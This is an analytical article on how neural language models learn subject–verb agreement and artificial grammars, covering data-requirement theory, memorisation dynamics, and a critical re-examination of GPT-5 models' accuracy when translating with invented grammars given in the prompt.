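Two languages can have the same vocabulary and about the same number of rules and still differ in difficulty. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) compared 96 languages that express the same meanings. They simplified about 4.1 million sentences from a 100-million-word English corpus, converted them into representations of meaning, and used a computer grammar for each language to generate sentences from these representations. The languages combine three clause word orders, two noun-phrase word orders, two case systems, two types of subordinate clause and four types of nominalisation (a noun phrase that describes an event, such as "John's destruction of the city").

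For each language, three GPT-2-small models were trained from random weights for nearly three passes over about 4.1 million sentences. The test covered 34 grammatical phenomena, with 100 minimal pairs per phenomenon in each language. The models' average accuracy was 88.4%.

None of the 34 phenomena is subject–verb agreement. Main verbs end in *-s* whatever the subject, as in *I eats appleca*, "I eat an apple". The scores of 99.4% and 99.7% for the form of the main verb therefore show only that the models had learned to expect this ending.

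Case marking is closer to agreement. In *appleca*, the ending *-ca* marks the apple as the patient, the thing eaten. Half of the languages use *-ca* this way, and the other half put it on the agent, the one who eats. As with agreement, a model has to relate a noun to its verb to get the form right, but in case marking the form depends on the noun's role rather than on a feature of another word.

Accuracy on these markers varied a lot with the type of phrase:

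| Participant | Main clause | Subordinate clause | Nominalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only participant ("Mary sleeps") | 87.7% | 75.2% | 82.1% |
| Agent | 96.6% | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| Patient | 97.9% | 97.7% | 90.1% |

Frequency could partly explain the results for agents. Of the 4.1 million source sentences, about 1.8 million were transitive main clauses and about 675,000 had a subordinate clause. The training data had only about 264,000 nominalisations, and 83% of them didn't mention any participant. About 25,000 mentioned an agent or sole participant. But frequency can't be the only factor, because even fewer nominalisations, about 19,000, mentioned a patient, and the models marked patients correctly far more often.

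Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld identify two others. Models generally found a role easier to learn with an ending than without one, which fits the relatively low scores for sole participants in main and subordinate clauses, where they never have an ending. Models also appeared to rely on familiar short sequences. In subordinate clauses, mistakenly putting a possessive ending on the agent can create a sequence that looks like "John's book", which the models may have preferred even though the whole sentence was ungrammatical.

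Word order also affected whether the models did better with marked patients or marked agents. In subject–verb–object languages, average accuracy over all 34 phenomena was 94.1% when *-ca* marked patients and 89.3% when it marked agents. When patients are marked, sentences with and without an object both start with an unmarked noun and a verb, as in *I eats appleca* and *Mary sleeps*. Marking agents breaks this shared pattern. In verb–object–subject languages, marking agents keeps the two kinds of sentence alike at the start, and the models did better with marked agents (89.0% against 86.2%).

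The study used only one model size and one amount of data. It also used GPT-2's original tokenizer, the program that splits words into pieces. This tokenizer was designed for English and may split some of the invented forms in unhelpful places. The averages are still useful for comparing rules within this experiment, but they don't show how much an additional agreement rule would reduce accuracy.

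### Why more rules need more training data

The Random Hierarchy Model is an artificial grammar simple enough for researchers to calculate how much data a network needs. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced it to study how networks learn any data made of parts within parts, including sentences and images. It has five parameters:

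- *n_c* is the number of labels at the top of the hierarchy. The network's task is to work out which label produced a sequence.
- *L* is the number of levels of rules between the label and the sequence.
- *v* is the number of symbols available at each level.
- *m* is the number of rules for each symbol, or the number of different ways to rewrite it.
- *s* is the number of symbols that each rule produces.

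If s = 2 and L = 3, for example, a label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. The network receives only the eight symbols from the last step. The computer picks the rules at random when it creates the language and then keeps them fixed. No two symbols can produce the same group, so a sequence is never ambiguous.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples a deep network needs is approximately

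P* = n_c · m^L.

This is because the network has to detect slight differences in frequency. The rules are random, so some labels produce a given pair of symbols at the start of the sequence slightly more often than others do. Pairs that come from the same hidden symbol have the same pattern of frequencies across labels, so the network can learn to treat them as interchangeable. It can then replace each pair with its hidden symbol, halving the sequence's length, and repeat the process at the next level.

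These differences are hard to detect in a small sample. There are m^L ways to get from a label to a pair in a given position, and mv different pairs. Each pair therefore comes up m^L/(mv) times on average, and the typical difference between labels, relative to this average, is

signal = 1/√(m^L / (mv)).

With P training examples, each combination of label and pair occurs about P/(n_c·mv) times. The error from sampling, again relative to the average, is

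noise = 1/√(P / (n_c·mv)).

The network can learn once the noise falls to the size of the signal. Setting the two equal gives P = n_c·m^L, with the number of symbols, v, cancelling out.

With ten labels, ten symbols per level, eight rules per symbol, three levels and s = 2, the network needs about 10 × 8³ = 5,120 examples. The grammar can produce about 21 million different sequences, so this is roughly one in 4,000. Changing the grammar in different ways has very different effects:

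| Grammar, with ten labels | Symbols per level | Rules per symbol | Levels | Total rules | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 | 5,120 |
| More symbols | 20 | 8 | 3 | 400 | 5,120 |
| More symbols and more rules for each | 20 | 16 | 3 | 800 | 40,960 |
| One more level | 10 | 8 | 4 | 320 | 40,960 |

A network needs no more data to learn the language with 400 rules than the one with 240, but it needs eight times as much to learn the one with 320. The total number of rules is a poor guide to how much training data a network needs. The number of alternatives for each symbol and the number of levels between the words and what the network predicts matter much more.

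Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with one more layer than the grammar had levels. They made the networks wide enough that extra width no longer improved accuracy. The formula closely matched the number of examples the networks needed to cut their error to a tenth of that from guessing. When the researchers chose rules that removed the differences in frequency, similar networks did little better than guessing in most of the resulting languages, even after training on more than 90% of all possible sequences. Hobbs and McCoy's networks had a similar problem at α = 0, where the training data contained no statistical clue to which noun was the subject.

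The formula is based on experiments and an approximate argument, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes it as a conjecture.

#### From labels to the next word

A language model predicts words, not labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, used the same kind of grammar but trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the ones before it. To use information from ℓ levels up, the network needs about

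P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

training examples. They tested transformers with three layers on sequences of eight symbols, with v = 32, s = 2 and m = 8. The formula then gives about 340 examples for using the symbol right before the last one, about 22,000 for using the last three, and about 1.4 million for using all seven. The transformers improved in steps at roughly these points.

This fits the familiar fact that agreement is harder with a distant subject than with a nearby one. The statistical relationship between two symbols is weaker when they are far apart, so a network needs more data to detect it. Vocabulary size also matters in this version, since P_ℓ grows roughly in proportion to v when m is fixed and much smaller than v.

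A larger vocabulary can require much more training if it also gives each symbol more alternatives. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained two-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters on four-symbol sequences, with 128 new sequences at every step. The sequences came from a related grammar in which some rules are more likely than others. In "sparse" grammars, each symbol uses only a handful of rules, however large the vocabulary, while in "dense" grammars the number of rules per symbol grows with the vocabulary.

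When the vocabulary doubled, training on a sparse grammar took about 1.4 times as long. On a dense grammar, learning to use the neighbouring symbol took twice as long, and learning to use the whole context took eight times as long. Verb endings are closer to the sparse case, because the verb's class and the subject's features determine the ending. The choice of verb after a given noun is usually much more open.

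#### How closely the model resembles agreement

The Random Hierarchy Model captures one important part of learning agreement. A network has to discover that "dogs" and "keys" belong to the same hidden group, plural nouns, before it can use that group to predict a verb several words away. The groups are unlabelled, so the network has to infer them from the statistics of the sentences.

The model also leaves out much of natural language. Every sequence has the same tree shape, so the distance between two related symbols never changes and no phrase is optional, as a prepositional phrase can be. All the rules for a symbol are equally likely, whereas in real text some words and constructions are far more common than others. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge these limits. They also note that their grammars are context-free, and such grammars can describe most but not all of the syntax of natural languages.

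A more important difference for agreement is that the rules in the Random Hierarchy Model are random, so learning one doesn't help with the others. In an agreement language, the grammar repeats the same few structural rules for every class and number. A network that learned "the verb matches its subject" once and applied it to all the classes would need less data than the number of separate rules suggests. The formulas are therefore useful for identifying which kinds of growth are likely to require much more data, but not for predicting how many sentences a particular agreement language requires.

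Tosolini and Blevins's results are consistent with this. The amount of text their networks needed grew roughly in line with the number of endings, much more slowly than if each new class had multiplied the alternatives at every level.

### When memorising takes over

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found that a network learns the categories behind its examples first and memorises the examples later. They invented 250 words and divided them into five categories of 50, called M, N, P, Q and U. An N word always follows an M word, and a Q word always follows a P word. The U words are filler.

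This resembles a very simple form of agreement. M and P could be singular and plural nouns, and N and Q the singular and plural verbs that follow them. However, the form of a word doesn't show its category, and no verb has both a singular and a plural form.

There are 2,500 possible M–N pairs and 2,500 possible P–Q pairs. Each of the 5,000 pairs occurred in exactly one five-word sequence, and another 5,000 sequences contained only filler. Wang and colleagues shuffled the sequences and used 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A typical M word therefore occurred in training with about 40 of the 50 N words. None of the test pairs appeared in training, although the words in them did.

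They trained transformers of three sizes. The smallest had two layers, 8 numbers to represent each word, and roughly 6,000 parameters. The middle one had four layers, 32 numbers per word, and roughly 67,000 parameters, and the largest had four layers, 128 numbers per word, and roughly 860,000 parameters. They then added up the probability each network gave to all 50 N words after an M word. The total would be 20% for a network that had learned nothing and 100% for one that had learned the category perfectly.

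On held-out pairs, the middle network reached close to 100% after about 1,000 training steps, or about eight passes through the data. The largest learned the categories even sooner. Wang and colleagues then kept training these two networks for 500,000 steps, about 4,000 passes. Their performance on held-out pairs gradually declined, most of all in the largest network. The smallest, which they trained for only 5,000 steps, did not decline.

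Wang and colleagues also tested how networks treat words outside the vocabulary. A network stores each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The team averaged the points for the M words and the P words separately, then tested artificial "words" at intervals along the line between the two averages. Early in training, points nearer the M average led the network to predict N words, and points nearer the P average led it to predict Q words. In the largest network, this pattern had appeared by step 300 but had weakened by step 76,000. Eventually, even the M average itself no longer led the network to predict an N word, although it still handled the real M words fairly well.

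The largest network thus kept much of what it had learned about familiar words but lost the broader category around them. An experimenter who tested it only on familiar words late in training could miss this loss. But the artificial points aren't the same as new words with spellings or endings, so the result doesn't directly explain why Tosolini and Blevins's models did badly on new verbs.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured memorisation more precisely. They trained networks on a million six-word strings, built from 60 words in six categories of ten, and held out other combinations of the same words. They scored each string in bits, where fewer bits means the network gave the string a higher probability. A network that treats all 60 words as equally likely at every position would score 35.4 bits per string. One that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised nothing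 about the training strings would score 20.9. A score below 20.9 on the training strings therefore shows that the network has memorised something about them.

At first, the scores for training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. What happened next depended on the size of the network:

| Network | Approximate parameters | Later in training | Training strings more probable than a held-out string |
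|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 numbers per word | 2,000 | Both scores stay near 20.9 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 numbers per word | 29,000 | Training strings go below 20.9 bits, held-out strings rise | About 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 numbers per word | 208,000 | The same, but with a much wider gap | Nearly 100% |

These networks trained for a million steps, or 128 passes through the data. Hobbs and McCoy's networks made four passes, and Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's made fewer than three. Memorisation is probably less of a risk with so few passes, but Hobbs and McCoy's networks still came to depend on particular pairs when α was high, because the same pairs recurred in different sentences.

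Wang and colleagues' languages are also easier than most agreement languages in one respect. The N word comes right after the M word, so there is only ever one possible controller. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models take longer to reach their best accuracy on natural-language sentences with an attractor. A network may therefore learn which nouns are plural well before it learns which noun the verb should match.

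## Translation accuracy as a grammar in the prompt grows

When the rules of an invented language are in the prompt, a model only has to find and apply the ones it needs. In April 2026, Petty and colleagues tested how well models do this as the grammar gets larger. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, translated nearly every sentence correctly when the grammar had 57 rules, but fewer than half when it had 8,037. Almost all of the extra rules appear to be dictionary entries, so the experiment shows much more about vocabulary than about sentence structure.

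### Translating one sentence

Petty and colleagues used synchronous grammars. Each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language, so a sentence and its translation grow together. Their sample prompt includes these rules:

```
TP    → ⟨NP_SUBJ TBAR,  TBAR NP_SUBJ⟩
TBAR  → ⟨T VP,          VP T⟩
VBAR  → ⟨V OBJ_PHRASE,  OBJ_PHRASE V⟩
PROPN → ⟨sirlob, zatpuj⟩
V     → ⟨rofxew, tuvrol⟩
PROPN → ⟨livhuj, vacfaq⟩
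```

TP is a clause, NP_SUBJ is its subject and TBAR is the rest of it. T stands for tense, VP and VBAR for the verb phrase, V for the verb, OBJ_PHRASE for the object and PROPN for a name. The model has to translate *sirlob rofxew livhuj*:

| Step | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the clause | NP_SUBJ TBAR | TBAR NP_SUBJ |
| Expand TBAR | NP_SUBJ T VP | VP T NP_SUBJ |
| Expand the verb phrase | NP_SUBJ T V OBJ_PHRASE | OBJ_PHRASE V T NP_SUBJ |
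| Add the words | *sirlob rofxew livhuj* | *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj* |

Tense is silent in both languages, so it does not appear in the answer. The full derivation also includes a silent symbol at the start of the sentence and a few rules that only rename a phrase. It uses 15 of the 57 rules, ten structural and five lexical.

The sentence has the same structure as "Anna sees Tom", but the second language puts the object first. A model that replaced each word in place would produce *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*, which is grammatical in the second language but means "Tom sees Anna".

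The prompt explains the notation and suggests working out the sentence's structure before translating it, though the model may use any method of reasoning. The prompt includes no example translations, so the model has to rely on the grammar. An answer scores 0 if it isn't in the required format. Each verb in the sample has only one form, so these two languages have no agreement. Petty and colleagues tested the effect of agreement in a separate experiment.

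### Accuracy from 57 to 8,037 rules

The sentences in the main experiment had between 3 and 50 words. They could be this long because the object of a verb can be another clause, as in "Anna thinks that Tom says that...". All the scores are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each model translated 240 sentences at each grammar size. The exact-match scores of the two best models were:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
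|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.967 | 0.975 |
| 117 | 0.979 | 0.946 |
| 837 | 0.912 | 0.575 |
| 4,037 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 8,037 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, did as well as the full model on the smallest grammar, but with 8,037 rules it got only three of the 240 sentences right. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, scored 0.046 with 57 rules and 0 with 4,037 or more. Three versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, translated no sentences correctly in this experiment.

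### What grew

The grammar sizes are consistent with a fixed core of 37 rules plus 20 to 8,000 content words. In the 57-rule grammar, the core would consist of the 26 structural rules and 11 rules for function words such as determiners and pronouns. The 20 content words in that grammar are five verbs, five nouns, five names and five adjectives.

We can only infer that the core stayed the same. Petty and colleagues describe a program that builds grammars from settings such as word order, but they print only the 57-rule grammar in full and don't name any public code. Still, all seven sizes in the full results fit the pattern, which is unlikely to be chance.

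Petty and colleagues suggest that models struggle to apply a larger set of rules over longer derivations. But adding words to a dictionary doesn't make any derivation longer. *Sirlob rofxew livhuj* takes 15 rules to derive whether the dictionary has 20 content words or 8,000, though a larger dictionary makes the right 15 harder to find.

One reason is the length of the prompt. The sample's content-word rules average about 33 characters, so 8,000 of them would take roughly 260,000 characters, about as much text as a short novel. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model could not be tested on the larger grammars because they did not fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

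A longer dictionary also contains more words that look alike. Words in the sample are made of syllables such as *rof* and *xew*, each a consonant, a vowel and another consonant. With 21 consonants and five vowels, only 2,205 syllables are possible. If the program picks syllables at random, each word in a dictionary of 8,000 shares its first syllable with three or four others on average, while a word in a dictionary of 20 usually shares its first syllable with no others.

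The experiment can't separate these two effects. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the dictionary at 20 words and adding irrelevant text until the prompt was as long as the one with 8,000 words, or by choosing 8,000 words that look as different from each other as possible.

### Word order

In a second experiment, the first language always had subject–verb–object order, as in English. The second language had the same order, subject–object–verb order, or object–verb–subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. The grammars again ranged from dozens of rules to about 8,000:

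| Model and grammar size | Subject–verb–object | Subject–object–verb | Object–verb–subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 46 rules | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| GPT-5, 8,026 rules | 0.246 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5-mini, 826 rules | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5-nano, 46 rules | 0.892 | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion), 46 rules | 0.371 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 was almost as accurate with the rare object-first word order as with the English one, so it was using the rules in the prompt and not falling back on the most familiar order.

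GPT-5-nano, one of the smaller models, translated 89% of sentences correctly with the smallest grammar when the word order stayed the same. When the order changed, it still found the right words about 80% of the time but usually put them in the wrong order. The smallest models' low scores in the main experiment, where the order also changed, therefore don't show that they couldn't use the dictionary.

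The subject–verb–object column also gives the best evidence of why GPT-5 got worse. When both languages have the same word order, a model can translate by replacing one word at a time, without working out the sentence's structure. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 0.996 to 0.246. In this condition it never produced the right words in the wrong order, at any grammar size, so all its failures involved the words themselves.

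Larger dictionaries can still affect how well a model applies structural rules. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini produced the right words in the wrong order for about 1% of sentences when the grammar had 117 rules and 23% when it had 837. These errors made up more than half of its failures at 837 rules, even though the structural rules had probably not changed. Perhaps the model had more trouble keeping track of the structure when it also had to search a longer list, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

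### How many words were wrong

Because exact match requires every word to be right, it can make a small change in the error rate look like a collapse. If a model gets each word right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a whole sentence of *n* words right is

A = qⁿ, so q = A^(1/n).

For a 15-word sentence, GPT-5's score of 0.967 gives q = 0.998, or an error rate of about 0.2% per word. A score of 0.487 gives q = 0.953, or 4.7% per word. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

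| Content words (inferred) | GPT-5 errors per word | GPT-5-mini errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 800 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 4,000 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 8,000 | 4.7% | 25% |

On this estimate, both models' error rates rise roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, and neither model's accuracy drops suddenly at any particular size. From 800 words upwards, GPT-5's error rate is between about 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points for every 1,000 words in the dictionary, and GPT-5-mini's is between 3 and 5 points.

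The estimate depends on the assumption that errors are independent, which the results for sentence length can help to test. Petty and colleagues report accuracy for five groups of sentences, from about 5 words to about 36, but they combine all the grammar sizes. To predict these scores, one can take the error rate for each of the seven grammar sizes, calculate the chance of a perfect translation at each length, and average the results:

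| Typical length in words | GPT-5, actual | GPT-5, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| 10.5 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| 15.5 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| 20.5 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| 36.5 | 0.734 | 0.666 |

The prediction is close for sentences of up to about 20 words, but GPT-5 did better than predicted on the longest ones. This may be because long sentences repeat some words, which the model only has to find once. In the word-order experiment, the same calculation for subject–object–verb languages comes within about two percentage points of GPT-5's accuracy at every length. For the longest sentences, with about 32 words, the predicted accuracy is 0.555 and the actual accuracy was 0.565.

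Averaging over grammar sizes also makes sentence length seem to matter little for GPT-5-mini, whose score fell only from 0.615 on the shortest sentences to 0.467 on the longest. The model got nearly everything right with the three smallest grammars and nearly everything wrong with the three largest, so length could make much difference only with the grammars in between. The combined figures are therefore a misleading measure of how well it handles long sentences.

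A good fit to these averages doesn't prove that errors are independent, however. BLEU, which gives credit for shared sequences of one to four words, provides another check. If each word is right with probability *q*, the shares of correct single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four are about q, q², q³ and q⁴. BLEU is then roughly

(q · q² · q³ · q⁴)^(1/4) = q^2.5.

With 8,037 rules, per-word error rates of 4.7% for GPT-5 and 25% for GPT-5-mini predict BLEU scores of about 0.89 and 0.49. The actual scores were 0.78 and 0.14. Part of GPT-5's gap could come from sentences with the right words in the wrong order, and from short sentences, where one error lowers the score more. GPT-5-mini's gap is far too large to be explained this way. Its errors must have been concentrated, with many translations almost entirely wrong, so the 25% estimate is much too low. The 4.7% estimate for GPT-5 is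 reasonable as a rough figure, but probably somewhat low.

### The kinds of error

Petty and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors with a program that compared its output with the two vocabularies. Three kinds were the most common:

- **Wrong word recalled.** The model uses a real word of the second language that doesn't belong in the sentence, as if it had translated "cat" into French as *chien*, "dog".
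- **Word left untranslated.** The model copies a word of the first language into its answer.
- **Word omitted.** The translation lacks a word that it should contain.

One translation can contain several kinds of error. GPT-5 also sometimes invented words that were in neither language or misspelled real ones, mostly when the second language used another script. It occasionally used an English word, such as "the".

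If models mainly have difficulty finding the right entry in a long list of similar words, they should make recall errors. But the program categorises only the answer, so it can't show how an error came about. A model might find the wrong entry, or find the right one and then write a different word at the end of a long piece of reasoning.

The experiment on scripts also shows that a model can score zero for reasons unrelated to grammar. GPT-5 scored 0.996 with a 46-rule grammar when the second language was written in Hebrew letters, but 0 at every grammar size when the letters carried vowel marks. Petty and colleagues think models have trouble producing character sequences that were rare in their training data. The scoring may also have contributed, because a computer can store the same Hebrew letter and its marks in more than one order, and an exact comparison could treat these versions as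 different.

### Two experiments that disagree

The main experiment and the word-order experiment give very different scores for what should be nearly the same task. Petty and colleagues write that the main experiment translated from subject–verb–object into subject–object–verb order, which was also one of the conditions in the word-order experiment. GPT-5's scores on the two were:

| Content words (inferred) | Main experiment | Word-order experiment |
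|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| 800 | 0.912 | 0.879 |
| 4,000 | 0.750 | 0.529 |
| 6,000 | 0.688 | 0.338 |
| 8,000 | 0.487 | 0.212 |

Each score is based on 240 sentences, so the standard error of the difference in the last row is about 4 percentage points. The difference itself is more than 27 points, so chance in the choice of sentences can't explain it. For a 15-word sentence, a score of 0.212 corresponds to an error rate of about 10% per word, twice the rate in the main experiment.

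The main experiment seems to be the exception. The experiments on word order and scripts include five conditions in which the second language used the Latin alphabet, with or without accents. With 8,026 rules, GPT-5 scored between 0.208 and 0.246 in all five.

A difference in word order could explain the gap. The 57-rule sample grammar is the same size as the smallest grammar in the main experiment, but it produces object–verb–subject sentences, as the derivation above shows. But if the main experiment used that order throughout, the corresponding score in the word-order experiment would be 0.208, and the gap would be just as large.

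The grammar sizes in the word-order experiment are round numbers plus 26, whereas those in the other experiment are round numbers plus 37. The sample has 11 function-word rules, so the difference may only reflect how these rules were counted. Even if the grammars did differ by 11 rules, that seems unlikely to halve GPT-5's accuracy when there are 8,000 others.

Some grammars also seem to be harder than others of about the same size. In the script experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored only 0.812 and 0.804 on a 66-rule grammar with Cyrillic letters, though both scored above 0.9 on the grammars just smaller and just larger. Something in that grammar probably made it harder for both models. Sentences from the same grammar are therefore not fully independent tests, and error bars based on 240 sentences are too narrow.

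But one difficult grammar can't explain a gap that appears at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 words. The gap could come from a difference in how Petty and colleagues ran GPT-5, such as how much reasoning it did before answering. GPT-5-mini's scores don't help much in finding the cause, because with the largest grammars they were close to zero in both experiments.

The agreement experiment makes the number of rules look even less reliable as a measure of difficulty. GPT-5-mini scored 0.683 with a grammar of 10,000 rules in that experiment's condition without agreement, but 0.013 with 8,037 rules in the main experiment. The grammars in the two experiments must have differed in some other important way. Those in the agreement experiment have round-number sizes, with no fixed core added.

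GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini became less accurate with larger dictionaries in every experiment that used ordinary Latin letters and had no agreement, so the direction of the main result is still secure. The size of the decline is much less certain, and the figure of 0.487 is not a reliable estimate of GPT-5's accuracy on 8,000-word languages in general.

### Where the published results stop

The published curve ends at 8,037 rules, and the newest models tested were released in 2025. Linzen's publication list includes the study only as a preprint and shows no follow-up with newer models. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which could well have lower error rates per word. Because exact match requires every word to be correct, even a modest improvement would raise the scores a lot. If GPT-5's per-word error rate of 4.7% were halved, its score on 15-word sentences would rise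 from 0.49 to about 0.70.

The closest test of 2026 models is *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, translated between English and 21 existing constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. The prompts contained no grammar, so the results can't extend the curve of accuracy against grammar length.

One part of the study by Jeong and colleagues suggests a way to test whether dictionary search is the main problem. For translation into English, they used a program to find the dictionary entry with the spelling most similar to each word in the sentence and added those entries to the prompt, so the model didn't have to search a full dictionary. For languages with vocabularies invented from scratch, this raised the average chrF++ score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by 9.8 points out of 100.

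An experimenter could apply the same method to a synchronous grammar by giving a model all the structural rules but only the dictionary entries that the sentence needs. If GPT-5's accuracy on sentences from the 8,037-rule grammar then returned to about 97%, the decline would be due entirely to the longer dictionary. If it stayed well below that, the sentences would have to be harder in some way that the number of rules doesn't measure.

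## How agreement changes translation accuracy

With a 25-rule grammar in the prompt, GPT-5 translated 99.6% of sentences correctly when neither language had agreement, but only 40% to 45% when one or both did. Petty and colleagues conclude that agreement strongly affects translation accuracy. However, GPT-5-mini had almost identical scores, even in a condition where the endings should hardly matter. Much of the drop may therefore come from the test rather than from difficulty with agreement.

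### The four conditions

In this experiment, a verb can carry an ending for the person (first or third) and number of its subject. The first language, the second language, both or neither may have these endings. Petty and colleagues illustrate the conditions with invented forms:

| Subject | Neither | First language only | Both | Second language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | *na lam* → *ni tor* | *na lammi* → *ni tor* | *na lammi* → *ni torik* | *na lam* → *ni torik* |
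| "He" or "she" | *sa lam* → *su tor* | *sa lamsu* → *su tor* | *sa lamsu* → *su toro* | *sa lam* → *su toro* |
| "They" | *ran lam* → *ren tor* | *ran lamsar* → *ren tor* | *ran lamsar* → *ren toron* | *ran lam* → *ren toron* |

When only the first language has endings, *lammi*, *lamsu* and *lamsar* all become *tor*. The model has more forms to recognise, but it never has to choose an ending. When both languages have endings, the model can translate *lammi* directly as *torik* without using the subject.

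The model needs the subject to choose an ending only when the second language has endings and the first does not, because *lam* could then become *torik*, *toro* or *toron*. But in that condition any of the three forms receives full credit, even in *ni toron*, which combines the word for "I" with the ending for "they". So none of the four scores is a strict test of agreement.

### Accuracy by grammar size and sentence length

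GPT-5's exact-match scores were:

| Rules in the grammar | Neither | First language only | Both | Second language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.996 | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.421 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
| 5,000 | 0.796 | 0.346 | 0.329 | 0.346 |
| 10,000 | 0.729 | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.246 |

Without agreement, accuracy starts near 100% and falls by 27 points as the grammar grows. With agreement, it starts low and falls by 4 to 16 points. But as a share of its initial score, GPT-5 lost 27% without agreement, 10% when only the first language had agreement, 25% when both did and 40% when only the second did. The table is therefore poor evidence that a larger dictionary matters less in a language with agreement.

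Petty and colleagues also report that models do worst when only the second language has agreement. For GPT-5, the evidence for this is weak because the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Its average exact-match score over all seven grammar sizes was 0.359 when only the second language had agreement, 0.376 when only the first did and 0.384 when both did.

Sentence length had a much larger effect in the conditions with agreement:

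| Typical length in words | Neither | First language only | Both | Second language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.948 | 0.573 | 0.530 | 0.489 |
| 10.5 | 0.914 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.447 |
| 15 | 0.909 | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.338 |
| 19.5 | 0.846 | 0.267 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| 33 | 0.872 | 0.177 | 0.224 | 0.176 |

Longer sentences tend to have more clauses and so more verbs. If 40% of clauses go wrong, a one-clause sentence has a 60% chance of being right, and a three-clause sentence has a chance of 0.6³, or about 22%. This fall is close to the one in the "first language only" column. But it would occur whether the model mishandled 40% of the verbs or a fault in the test affected 40% of them, so we can't tell from sentence length which explanation is right.

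### Signs of a ceiling

The strongest evidence of a fault in the test is that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had identical scores on each of the four smallest grammars, both when only the first language had agreement and when only the second did. In the first case, each model correctly translated 96, 101, 101 and 75 of the 240 sentences per grammar (0.400, 0.421, 0.421 and 0.312). If the two models had failed on unrelated sentences, their totals would typically have differed by about nine on each grammar.

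Their wrong answers were also about equally far from the expected ones. With 25 rules and agreement only in the first language, both models had a BLEU score of 0.828 and a chrF++ score of 0.900. Since a correct translation has a BLEU score of 1, the average for the incorrect ones must have been

(0.828 − 0.400) / (1 − 0.400) ≈ 0.71.

A 15-word translation with one wrong word in the middle scores 0.80, and one with two wrong words far apart scores about 0.58. The failed translations were therefore mostly right, and probably had only one or two wrong words each.

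Adding agreement to the first language cut the accuracy of all three models by about the same proportion, even though GPT-5-nano is much weaker than the other two. With 25 rules, each model scored about 40% of what it scored without agreement. A harder task usually widens the gap between weaker and stronger models, as changing the word order did.

This is what one would expect if about 60% of the test sentences were impossible for any model to get right. GPT-5-nano's score with agreement should then be its score without agreement, multiplied by the proportion that GPT-5 kept. The averages for the four smallest grammars are:

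| Which language has agreement | GPT-5-nano, predicted | GPT-5-nano, actual |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.343 | 0.327 |
| Both | 0.375 | 0.315 |
| Second only | 0.348 | 0.250 |

The prediction is close when only the first language has agreement. When the second language has it, GPT-5-nano scored 6 to 10 points lower than predicted, more than chance would explain. It may have had trouble producing the endings or choosing between several translations of the same word, but most of its drop in accuracy matches the drop that all three models share.

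This ceiling is an inference from the scores. Petty and colleagues do not report one, and its cause is unclear from the scores alone. The stored translations may contain something that the prompt does not call for. For example, the prompt without agreement tells models to leave out silent symbols, so if some stored translations kept them, every model would fail on those sentences. Alternatively, all three models, which come from the same company, may misread the agreement rules in the same way, in which case the ceiling would be a weakness of these models.

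The code and data aren't public, and the appendix includes none of the agreement grammars, so outside researchers can't check the grammars or see which words the models got wrong.

### Whether GPT-5 chose the right endings

When only the second language has agreement, exact-match accuracy is higher than bag-of-words accuracy. With 25 rules, GPT-5 scored 0.408 on exact match and 0.283 on bag of words, which ignores word order. This would be impossible if both methods used the same answer, because every exact match would also be a bag-of-words match.

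GPT-5 got 98 sentences right by exact match and 68 by bag of words, probably because exact match accepted any listed verb form, while bag of words required the forms in a single stored translation. At least 30 of the translations accepted by exact match therefore had a different verb form from the stored one.

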